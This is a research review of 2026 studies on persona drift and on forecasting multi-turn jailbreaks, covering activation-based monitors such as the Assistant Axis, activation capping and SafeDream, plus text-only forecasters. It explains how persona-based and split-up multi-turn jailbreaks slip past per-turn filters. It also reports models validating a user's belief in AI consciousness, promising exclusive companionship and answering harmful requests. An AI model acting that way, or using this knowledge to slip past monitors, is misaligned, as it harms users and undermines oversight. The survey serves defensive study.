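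The models took the reward at the first step in 6.2% of episodes and at some point in 17.6%. After the first step, the hazard averaged about 0.7% per step. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-OSS-20B failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the game. The hazard therefore rises only for some models in some settings, and a forecaster that used the turn number as a warning sign would need to learn a different curve for each model.

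### Drift that levels off

Drift doesn't have to end in a failure, so some researchers measure how far behaviour has moved at each turn instead of waiting for an event. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared three open models with GPT-4.1, which served as a reference for staying on task. Given the same conversation, each model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The researchers measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

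D_t = Σ q_t(y) × log( q_t(y) / p_t(y) )

Here q_t(y) is the tested model's probability for token y at turn t, and p_t(y) is GPT-4.1's. The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities.

In one task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a chattier tone and personal anecdotes. In another, they played customers with a fixed goal, such as changing a flight. Divergence fluctuated but didn't keep growing. To explain this, Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

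D_(t+1) − D_t = a + b × D_t

The slope b was negative in every case. The paper interprets this as a restoring force that pulls the model back towards a stable level of −a/b.

A negative slope is weak evidence of such a force, however. If the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around an average of 15, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one by chance, and the fitted line would have slope b = −1 and intercept a = 15. The published line for Llama 3.1 70B has b = −1.05 and a = 15.5. Each conversation on the rewriting task also had only eight turns, and so only seven changes between turns. It is safer to conclude that divergence showed no upward trend over eight turns.

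Reminding the simulated customers of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6–12%. It also raised another model's rating of how well they stayed in role from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. On the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated stable level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6, but the level for the 70B version rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

### Twenty-three models and 57 coding sessions

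Eight turns is very short compared with sessions with coding agents, which can now run for hours. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real sessions from 29 volunteers using Claude Code and Codex CLI, two tools in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns.

Ding and colleagues copied each session at fixed positions, asked the model a question about itself in the copy, and then discarded the copy, because asking in the original session could have changed what followed. For example, they asked for the model's favourite programming language. In a fresh chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might answer "Python". A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the default assistant).

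They asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The drift score is the difference:

drift = average score after filler − average score after the real session

This control separates the effect of length from the effect of content. The main comparison tested 23 models from ten organisations on one session of 1,242 user turns, with questions at 12 positions. Drift ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B to +0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.6 reached +1.00, but at only one position. Seventeen models drifted by at least 0.30, and neither a model's developer nor whether it was built for reasoning predicted how much it drifted. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 drifted by +1.20, GPT-6 hardly drifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

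Across all 57 sessions, the drift was generally present at the first measurement, about a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. Most of the measurements gave the model a fixed window of roughly 30,000 characters, which could have hidden a slow build-up, but tests with the whole session showed the same pattern. Compaction, in which the tool replaces a long history with a summary, made almost no difference, with an average change in drift of −0.03 over 169 compactions.

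Filler did not have the same effect as real work, which fits poorly with the idea that a model gradually forgets its character as the context fills up. This doesn't directly test attention decay, which concerns instructions in a system prompt, because Ding and colleagues measured a character acquired in training. Sessions in shuffled order and sessions from unrelated projects caused similar drift, so the drift seems to depend mainly on working on real tasks in general rather than on anything particular that happened.

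The size of the effect is uncertain. The average for Claude Sonnet 5 across all sessions was only +0.165 on the scale from 0 to 3, and when five judge models scored the answers, the average was above zero with some judges and below zero with others. Scores from all five showed that some models drift more than others. The main comparison also gave every model a transcript written by Claude, so for other companies' models it measured how much they pick up from Claude's style.

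Stating a favourite programming language is harmless in itself, but the same sessions also led some models to give much longer answers and break formatting rules when the user asked for a single command with no explanation.

### Two models talking to each other

The influence of another model's style is easiest to study when two models talk without a person. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. They converted the replies into embeddings and subtracted each topic's average, so the remainder mostly reflected style.

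Ko and Geiping had models debate copies of themselves. Each model's conversations started near other models' conversations but moved towards an end region of their own, which Ko and Geiping call an attractor. Every model's region was further from the nearest other model's region than the typical spread within its own. The pattern also held when the models had no side to argue, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates.

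Different models pulled each other unequally. If s_A and s_B are the places where models A and B end up when talking to themselves, and m_A is where A ends up when talking to B, the pull on A is:

α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

A value of 0 means A did not move towards B's usual end point, and 1 means it moved the full distance towards it. Claude 4.5 Haiku moved least, with an average of 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, with 0.67. Claude also led its partners to comment more on the conversation itself.

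In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made largely of symbols. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor.

Knowing who the participants are can therefore help with forecasting before the conversation starts. Two models in the same conversation also need separate forecasts, because one may barely change while the other changes a lot. However, people are less predictable than a second model, and nobody in these debates was trying to bring the conversation back on course.

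### When to remind a model of its role

If behaviour drifts, a developer can remind the model of its role, either on a schedule or only when a monitor detects a change. In September 2026, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues) compared the two approaches using 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each.

Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. After every four messages, four judge models scored how strongly the student's symptoms showed, on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. A falling score meant the model was drifting out of character. Scheduled reminders came three times, and triggered reminders came up to five times, whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. Each reminder applied only to the next reply and was then removed from the context.

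| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full description of the character | Scheduled | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description of the character | Triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two-sentence reminder | Scheduled | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | Triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction | Triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

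Triggering reminders was no better overall than sending them on a schedule. The rate of decline differed by 0.11 points per measurement in favour of triggering (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.29). Triggering didn't reduce the number of reminders either, since the median was four for the full description and five for the short reminder.

The content of the reminder made a much larger difference. For the specific correction, another model compared the student's recent behaviour with how it behaved at the start and wrote a few sentences about what had changed, such as a symptom that no longer showed. These corrections nearly stopped the decline. Leins and colleagues didn't test specific corrections on a schedule, so the monitor may have been useful only for deciding what to write. The corrections also targeted the same symptoms that the judges scored, which probably helped.

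Without reminders, the score was still falling at the end, whereas Dongre and colleagues had found a stable level. Leins and colleagues point out that the two studies measure different things, since one compares a model with GPT-4.1 at every turn and the other compares it with its own earlier behaviour. Conversations about changing a flight also keep returning to the flight, while the friend in the ADHD conversations never mentions the assigned character. Even so, the decline was fastest at the start. The fitted slope accounts for about 12 of the 20 points lost, leaving roughly 8 for the interval between the first two measurements.

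In *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues ran 27 conversations of 12 turns with simulated users who held unsupported beliefs. Periodic prompts to stay grounded reduced the model's endorsement of those beliefs by 0.55 points on a scale from −1 to 4, compared with no intervention. A single safety instruction did about as well, but with only nine simulated users, the pilot could easily have missed a modest difference.

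Neither experiment tested a forecast. The trigger used by Leins and colleagues responded only after the character had faded by several points, and a scheduled reminder might have prevented some of that change. An alert before the behaviour changed could do better, and in 2026 researchers looked for early signals in models' activations and in the opening turns of jailbreaks.

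## Reading persona drift from inside the model, 2026

In January 2026, Lu and colleagues published a way to measure drift using a model's activations. Their measure, the Assistant Axis, is a direction in those activations that shows how close the model is to its default assistant character. They found it in three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

### Finding the axis

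With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers drew up a list of 275 roles, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts, hives and leviathans, and five system prompts for each role. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. The method has five steps:

1. The model answers every question under each of a role's five system prompts, which gives 1,200 answers per role.
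2. GPT-4.1 mini judges whether each answer plays the role fully, partly (while still identifying as an AI) or not at all.
3. The researchers average the model's activations over all the tokens in the answers that fully play the role. The result is one long list of numbers for each role, called a role vector.
4. They do the same for 1,200 answers in which the model behaves normally, either with no system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself".
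5. They average the role vectors and subtract the result from the default vector.

If d is the default vector and r_1 to r_n are the role vectors, then:

axis = d − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) / n

A model processes text in a series of layers, 64 in Qwen and 80 in Llama, and each layer has its own axis. Most of the measurements come from a middle layer.

Subtracting one average from another always produces some direction, so Lu and colleagues needed evidence that this one was meaningful. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default assistant was almost at the consultant end of this direction, but much nearer the middle of the others. The main direction also had a cosine similarity above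 0.71 with the Assistant Axis at the middle layer.

They then tested whether steering a model along the axis, by adding a multiple of the axis to its activations while it writes, changed its behaviour. When Qwen was told it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant end, it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks, which ask a model to play a character that would comply with harmful requests.

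### Measuring a reply

To place a reply on the axis, the researchers average its activations into a single vector, h, and calculate its projection, which is how far h extends in the direction of the axis. If v is the axis scaled to a length of 1, then:

projection = h · v = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + …

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two works the same way. Suppose the default vector is (7, 5) and the average role vector is (3, 2). The axis is the difference, (4, 3). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6).

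| Vector | Calculation | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant (7, 5) | 0.8 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 | 8.6 |
| Average role (3, 2) | 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 | 3.6 |
| Reply A (5, 4) | 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 | 6.4 |
| Reply B (3, 4) | 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 | 4.8 |
| Reply C (6, 0) | 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 0 | 4.8 |

If reply B comes after reply A, the model has moved away from the assistant. Replies B and C have the same projection even though their activations are very different, because the projection measures only how far the model is from the assistant, not which other character it has moved towards. In the real data, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant.

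### Four kinds of conversation

Lu and colleagues used this measure to follow simulated conversations about coding, writing, personal problems people take to a therapist, and the philosophy of AI. For each subject they invented five users with 20 topics each, giving 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in separate runs. People read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural.

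The models drifted only slightly in coding and writing conversations, staying within the normal assistant range, but moved well away from it in therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, none of whom was attempting a jailbreak.

The published curves are averages, so they don't show whether individual conversations drift smoothly or in sudden jumps. The last points on a curve may also average as few as ten conversations, the minimum the researchers required to include a turn.

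To find which messages came before low and high projections, they embedded each user message, grouped similar messages, and looked at where the model's next reply fell on the axis.

| Next reply far from the assistant | Next reply close to the assistant |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on itself, for example by accusing it of hedging | Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist |
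| Demanding to know what its experiences feel like | Technical questions |
| Asking for writing in a particular voice | Requests to edit or refine a text |
| Revealing emotional vulnerability | Practical how-to questions |

The subject of a conversation is therefore only a rough guide to persona drift. Conversations about writing stayed close to the assistant persona on average, but a request for a rougher, more ironic voice could still produce a reply far from it.

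Lu and colleagues describe the messages in the left column as causing drift. But they grouped messages by the position of the next reply, and a reply can be far from the assistant persona because the previous reply was already far from it.

### The latest message and momentum

Drift would be easier to forecast if it had momentum, meaning that a model that has started to move away from its usual character tends to keep going. Lu and colleagues tested how well the latest user message predicts the next reply, using about 15,000 messages for each model. They applied ridge regression, which suits inputs with many numbers, to each message's embedding to predict the next reply's position on the axis and its change from the previous reply.

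The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position (measured by R²), but only about 10% of the variation in the change in position. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest message, rather than on its previous position.

The figure for change is low because the regression used only the latest message, so it had no direct information about the position of the previous reply. Suppose a certain message usually produces a reply at position 5. The change is −3 if the previous reply was at 8, and 0 if it was at 5. The low figure therefore doesn't show that drift is unpredictable.

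A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the model has no momentum at all, and each reply's position depends only on the latest message and some independent random variation. Let k be the share of the variation in position that the message explains, and ρ the correlation between the positions that two consecutive messages call for. The share of the variation in change that the latest message explains is then:

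k(1 − ρ)² / (2(1 − kρ))

With k = 0.65 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 12%, close to the reported 10%. We would therefore expect both results from a model without momentum, but they don't rule momentum out. A more direct test would add the previous position to the regression and check whether it helps predict the next one. The latest message leaves between 23% and 47% of the variation in position unexplained, and some of that could come from earlier turns.

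One case study suggests that a model can return to its usual character after a jailbreak. The user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its projection fell at once, then dropped further when the user asked about the character's background. It rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, and after enough of these it was back in the assistant range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in about half of the repeated runs. This is a single conversation, and the recovery was only partial, but it fits the idea that new messages can outweigh an earlier shift.

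A conversation can build momentum even if the model has none, because users choose their next message partly in response to the last reply. Someone who mentions being lonely and gets an affectionate answer may reveal more, which then draws a reply even further from the assistant persona. Earlier turns therefore affect the model through what the user says next, and a regression on the latest message counts that influence as part of the message's effect.

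To forecast the model's position at turn 10 from the first three turns, a forecaster therefore mostly has to predict what the user will be saying by then. Early messages can help, because someone who begins with a painful breakup will probably still be talking about it several turns later. But by itself, a low projection at turn 3 is weak evidence about turn 10 if the user then asks for help with a spreadsheet.

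The simulated users had a fixed character and topic, which may have made their later messages more predictable than those of real people. The high figures for position also combine all four subjects, so the regression may have partly learned the difference between coding questions and emotional ones.

### From position to harm

Drift matters for safety only if it makes harmful behaviour more likely. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns by combining the 275 roles with ten harmless questions. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. For each opening, they compared the projection of the first reply with the share of harmful answers on the second turn.

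The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which when squared means that position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but replies far from it led to them only with some roles. For example, the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, although their projections were similar. A high projection, near the assistant end, is therefore a fairly good sign of safety, but a low one is a more ambiguous sign of danger.

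This makes position on the axis a risk factor, but the experiment didn't test a forecast. The researchers told the model to play the role, so it hadn't drifted into it over a conversation, and the instruction was still in the context when the harmful question arrived. That question always came on the next turn, whereas a forecaster would also have to predict whether the user will ever ask one. Lu and colleagues set no alert threshold and reported no false positive rate or lead time. Their results therefore don't show how often a falling projection at turn 3 would be followed by a harmful reply at turn 12.

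### Activation capping

A low projection can also trigger an immediate correction, with no forecast involved. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. It changes the activations h at a given layer as follows:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. If the projection h · v is above τ, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise the projection to τ.

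In the two-number example, reply A has a projection of 6.4, so capping at a threshold of 6 doesn't change it. Reply B has a projection of 4.8, which is 1.2 below the threshold. Capping adds 1.2 × (0.8, 0.6), which changes (3, 4) to (3.96, 4.72) and raises the projection to 6.

The name is confusing because the method sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses the clearer word "floor" for this and keeps "cap" for an upper limit. It applies both limits to the reasoning a model writes before it answers, to stop the model from earning high scores without doing the intended task.

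Lu and colleagues had to cap several layers at once to get useful effects. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The team set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-playing data. This is close to the average for the default assistant, so capping presumably adjusts many ordinary replies too.

Capping reduced harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its own summary. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so even a 60% reduction would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the figure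 is probably a little optimistic.

Evidence that capping helps with gradual drift comes only from case studies. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Without capping, Qwen called the user a pioneer and denied that the user was losing touch with reality, but with capping it hedged its claims about consciousness. In another, Qwen promised exclusive companionship to a user who was withdrawing from everyone else, but with capping it encouraged real-world connections.

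These comparisons replayed the user's original messages word for word. A real person might have responded differently to the more careful replies, so the case studies can't show how a capped conversation would have developed.

### Replications and disagreements

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the method in Qwen 3 32B with only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Its English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the 0.969 between two of the paper's runs. The axis therefore doesn't depend on exactly which of the original roles researchers use.

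The axis depends on the language. Yoo and colleagues extracted an axis in each of 30 other languages, and similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Random variation explains only part of the low Swahili figure, since two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. Similarity to the English axis was generally lower for languages with less text on the web, although Chinese was an exception, at 0.62. GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts, and nobody checked the translations.

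The position of the default assistant is a bigger problem for monitoring. In all 30 languages, its average projection fell below the threshold that Lu and colleagues had set for English. A monitor using that threshold would tend to flag ordinary conversations in Hindi or Spanish as drift, so each language probably needs its own threshold.

Steering still worked across languages. Yoo and colleagues tested a persona-based jailbreak in nine languages, and without steering, the model gave clear and useful help with harmful requests 51.1% of the time. Steering towards the assistant reduced this to 22.9%, while steering away raised it to 57.7%.

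Ding and colleagues got a less encouraging result with their long coding sessions. Real sessions had shifted Qwen 3 32B's answers about itself away from the usual assistant style in all 57 cases, by an average of 0.47 points on their scale from 0 to 3. They measured how far the projection had fallen and added back 50%, 100% or 150% of the drop. The projection recovered as intended, but the style of the answers did not, and the average score fell by 0.24 points.

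So a normal projection onto the axis doesn't guarantee normal behaviour. However, Ding and colleagues steered at a single layer, didn't check whether the text stayed fluent, and scored behaviours such as claiming to have preferences. They didn't measure harmful answers in this test, so the axis could still be useful for predicting those.

The main direction may also depend on which roles are chosen. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) reports the same kind of analysis with social roles arranged in five levels, from small-scale to large-scale. In Qwen and Llama models, the main direction followed those levels, and the default assistant was at about the third or fourth. So similarity to the assistant is the main difference among Lu and colleagues' 275 characters, but it needn't be the main difference among characters in general. Lu and colleagues recommend finding the Assistant Axis by subtracting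 averages, because the main direction may not match it in every model. But one of those averages is taken over the roles, so a very different list could change that result too.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) describe the shift in more detail in *Many Are My Names*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features, to compare the default assistant with assigned roles and with characters in stories. A core of features associated with the assistant persisted in assigned roles but not in story characters. Another group of features distinguished the detached assistant from a model immersed in a part, a state the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode.

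Strong emotion from the user sometimes triggered this state even when the model had no role to play, and its replies became theatrical. Gemma 3 4B entered it immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. Danilov and colleagues regard it as a counterpart of drift along the Assistant Axis. If the same difference exists in larger models, a forecaster might have several turns to warn about one model and none for another.

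It is uncertain whether these findings apply to the most capable models. Lu and colleagues tested no frontier models, reasoning models, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Outside researchers can't read the activations of closed models, so Ding and colleagues could measure drift in Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 only from their text. A developer could monitor its own models' activations, and Lu and colleagues suggest using the projection as a live measure during deployment.

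A monitor can use more than one direction. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, used contrasting personas to find directions related to deception and sycophancy. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, on each response's position along those directions. Across ten datasets, these probes generalised better than probes trained on raw activations. The probes detect behaviour that is already under way, whereas researchers studying multi-turn jailbreaks have tried to use activations to predict replies the model hasn't yet written.

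## Forecasting jailbreaks before the model complies, 2026

A multi-turn jailbreak spreads a forbidden aim over several messages that each look harmless, so a filter that reads one message at a time can easily miss it. But the attack takes several turns, which may leave time for a warning before the model complies.

### Why single-turn filters respond late

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepContext* that judging each turn alone works only if that turn contains all the information needed, which it doesn't when an attacker has split a request across turns.

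Filters that read the model's replies can detect little until the model has written something harmful. Yan and colleagues tested five single-turn filters on their main benchmark and measured average leads between −0.07 and −0.59 turns. Flagging the first harmful reply gives a lead of zero, so these filters must have missed the first harmful reply in some attacks and flagged only a later one.

Giving a filter the whole conversation doesn't reliably solve the problem. Albrethsen and colleagues tested four language models as filters, and none did better with the full conversation than with the last five turns. F1 fell from 0.51 to 0.42 for Meta's Llama Guard 4 and from 0.65 to 0.58 for GPT-5 nano. The researchers think a long harmless opening dilutes the signs of an attack. Rereading the whole conversation at every turn also takes more time and computation as it grows.

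*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different kind of detector. The detector calculates a text's gradient, the direction in which training on the text would change the model's weights, and compares it with a direction typical of unsafe requests. The AUROC was 0.98 when the harmless conversations were synthetic. With realistic harmless conversations, the detector worked best on single turns, and adding more context made it worse. Conversation history can help, but a detector needs a way to pick out the relevant parts.

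### How SafeDream works

SafeDream, which Yan and colleagues published in April 2026, reduces each turn to a short list of numbers and follows how the list changes. It monitors Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B without altering the model's weights. The system has five parts:

1. After each user message, and before the model replies, SafeDream reads 3,584 activations from layer 19, the layer most strongly linked to refusals in this model.
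2. It measures how far these activations extend along five directions associated with refusal, much as Lu and colleagues measured position along the Assistant Axis. A small network extracts another 64 numbers from the same activations. The resulting list of 69 numbers is the safety state.
3. A second small network converts the safety state into a risk score between 0 and 1. Its training target is the share of three safety classifiers that flag the model's next reply.
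4. A running total combines the risk scores from successive turns.
5. A transformer with 1.2 million parameters, called the transition model, predicts the next safety state from the earlier states and the user's messages. SafeDream uses it to imagine how the conversation might continue.

The running total is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for detecting a change in a series of measurements. SafeDream first converts each risk score r into log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)), which are zero for a risk of 50% and negative for anything lower. It then updates the total:

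G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + log-odds of risk − benign baseline)

The total starts at zero, and the baseline is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Suppose the baseline is −2 and the alarm level is 5:

| Turn | Risk | Log-odds | Log-odds minus baseline | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 73% | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The alarm comes at turn 3. A filter that compared each risk score with a fixed threshold of 75% would have stayed silent throughout.

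The maximum in the formula keeps the total from falling below zero, so an attacker can't use a harmless opening to offset later turns. If two turns with log-odds totalling −4 came before the three in the table, an ordinary sum would fall to −4 and then rise only to 2. With the floor at zero, the total still reaches 6.

Yan and colleagues cite a proof that CUSUM detects a change with the shortest possible delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that the measurements are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. Successive turns of a conversation aren't independent, so the proof is a reason to try CUSUM but doesn't guarantee it will be optimal here.

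The choice of baseline could also cause problems in long conversations. If the baseline equals the harmless average, upward and downward steps would balance out, except that the floor cuts off some downward steps, so the total tends to rise. Setting the baseline a little above the average would counteract this. Conversations in the main benchmark average only about five turns, too few for the effect to become obvious.

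### Imagining two kinds of future

SafeDream can raise an alarm before the total reaches the alarm level. When the total is in a grey zone just below that level, the system imagines eight futures in which the user sends messages taken from attacks and eight in which the user sends harmless ones. Each future lasts three turns. SafeDream draws the messages at random from its training data, and the transition model predicts the safety states that would follow, without writing any text. The running total continues through each imagined future, and the system compares the averages at the end:

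V_t = average final total with attack messages − average final total with harmless messages

In the example above, suppose the grey zone starts at 2.5 and V_t has to reach 5 to trigger an alarm. The total is 3 at turn 2, so SafeDream simulates the two kinds of future. If the attack futures end at an average of 11 and the harmless ones at 4, V_t is 11 − 4 = 7, and the alarm comes at turn 2 instead of turn 3.

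A large V_t means that the model would probably comply if the user kept pushing. V_t doesn't measure how likely the user is to do so, because the imagined messages are random samples rather than predictions of what this user will say. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, simulated plausible next replies in an online discussion and used them to hold back alerts rather than raise them earlier.

### SafeDream's results

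The main test used XGuard-Train, a collection of about 30,000 multi-turn attacks, each matched with a harmless conversation on the same topic. The event to forecast was compliance, defined as the first reply that at least two of the three classifiers flagged.

| Method | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | 0.908 | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| TARS | 0.895 | 85.4% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
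| X-Boundary | 0.877 | 87.9% | 7.0% | 0.33 |
| Circuit Breaker | 0.845 | 84.5% | 9.4% | 0.25 |
| SelfDefend | 0.818 | 63.8% | 22.0% | −0.07 |
| BingoGuard | 0.752 | 59.0% | 17.6% | −0.45 |
| GuardReasoner | 0.726 | 61.9% | 14.7% | −0.18 |
| R2-Guard | 0.688 | 52.3% | 18.8% | −0.59 |
| WildGuard | 0.650 | 72.6% | 22.4% | −0.53 |

On two smaller benchmarks, SafeDialBench and SafeMTData, SafeDream had leads of 1.20 and 1.06 turns and false positive rates of 6.6% and 8.0%.

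The bottom five methods are single-turn filters run at their default thresholds. Lower thresholds would have given earlier alerts but more false positives. TARS, X-Boundary and Circuit Breaker retrain the model to resist attacks rather than detect them, and Yan and colleagues counted each refusal as an alert. A model that answers the harmless early messages and refuses the first harmful request therefore gets a lead of zero, even though it did what its developers wanted. None of the eight methods is a detector designed to accumulate risk over several turns, so the table doesn't show whether SafeDream would beat a simpler system of that kind.

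Yan and colleagues average the lead over all attacks and count late alerts as negative. Their formula doesn't give a value for attacks that never trigger an alert, about 11% of the total for SafeDream.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as compliance. SafeDream's lead on XGuard-Train rises from 1.11 turns to 1.54 if all three classifiers have to agree. If a flag from one is enough, the lead falls to −1.53, meaning the alert comes about a turn and a half too late. SafeDream stays ahead of the four other methods in this comparison under every definition.

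Some of those single flags are presumably mistakes, but SafeDream's training gives them partial weight. Some of its lead may therefore come from reacting to conversations in which the model has already written something borderline. That would still help prevent worse replies, but it is easier than predicting compliance from an entirely harmless opening.

### What each part contributes

To find out what the parts of SafeDream contribute, the researchers removed them one at a time:

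| Version | Recall | False positive rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeDream | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| No imagined futures | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |
| Imagined attacks only | 86.2% | 25.6% | 1.01 |
| No running total | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| No refusal directions | 78.8% | 15.5% | 0.33 |
| No transition model | 83.0% | 9.8% | 0.30 |

The imagined futures account for about half of the lead. Leaving out the harmless ones and using only imagined attacks more than tripled the false positive rate. Without the running total, alerts came 0.38 turns earlier and caught more attacks, but interrupted nearly twice as many harmless conversations.

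The false positive rate rose from 7.9% to 10.2% when imagined futures were removed, but it should have fallen, because under the alarm rule imagined futures can only add alarms. The researchers may have changed other settings or retrained the risk network without imagined examples. The published scores for the full system and the version with imagined attacks only also can't all be right for the same set of conversations, because the second version has lower recall and three times the false positive rate but almost the same F1 (0.889, compared with 0.891 for the full system).

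Yan and colleagues also shuffled the turns to test whether their order matters. The AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.633, and a network that treated each turn separately scored only 0.517, close to guessing. They conclude that the evidence lies in how a conversation develops. But shuffling also lowered the score of the network that ignores order, from 0.517 to 0.410, so it must have disrupted something else. The version without the transition model, which the paper describes as single-turn classification, still caught 83% of attacks. The order of the turns probably helps, but this experiment doesn't show how much. A fairer test would shuffle the turns during training too, as Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil did with CRAFT.

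All the experiments used one small model from 2024. For any other model, a developer would need access to its activations and would have to find the refusal directions again and retrain the transition model. Yan and colleagues also say that SafeDream may need retraining to handle new types of attack.

### Forecasting the time to failure

For closed models such as GPT-4o, an outside forecaster has to work from text alone. Lin, Qian and colleagues introduced such a forecaster, RECAST, in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (July 2026). It predicts compliance by producing a time-to-risk distribution after each turn, which gives the probabilities that the model's first harmful reply will come in exactly one, two or three turns, or not within the next three.

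These probabilities are closely related to the hazard. Suppose it is 10% at the next turn, 20% at the one after that and 30% at the third:

| First harmful reply | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In one turn | 0.10 | 10.0% |
| In two turns | 0.90 × 0.20 | 18.0% |
| In three turns | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.30 | 21.6% |
| Not within three turns | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 | 50.4% |

RECAST adds the first three probabilities to get a risk score, here 49.6%, which would be just below an alert threshold of 50%. The distribution contains more information than the score, because a developer could respond differently to a failure expected at the next turn and one expected in three turns.

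RECAST calculates the distribution in four steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder converts each turn, including the model's reply, into an embedding of 1,024 numbers.
2. One part of the network examines recent turns and the changes between them. Another part stores information from anywhere earlier in the conversation in a set of memory slots.
3. The network uses the current turn to search both parts for relevant evidence. It combines what it finds into a "risk state" and records how that state has changed since the previous turn.
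4. A transformer reads the sequence of states and changes up to the current turn and produces the four probabilities.

During training, the main penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that RECAST gave to the correct outcome. If the failure came two turns later, the penalty would be 1.71 for a forecast that gave that outcome 18% and 0.22 for one that gave it 80%. The average penalty on the test data was 0.45, the same as if RECAST had given the correct outcome a probability of 64% every time.

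### RECAST's results

Lin and colleagues built a dataset of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless conversations. RECAST raised an alert before 88.3% of the failures, an average of 2.41 turns ahead. It also raised an alert in 12.3% of the harmless conversations.

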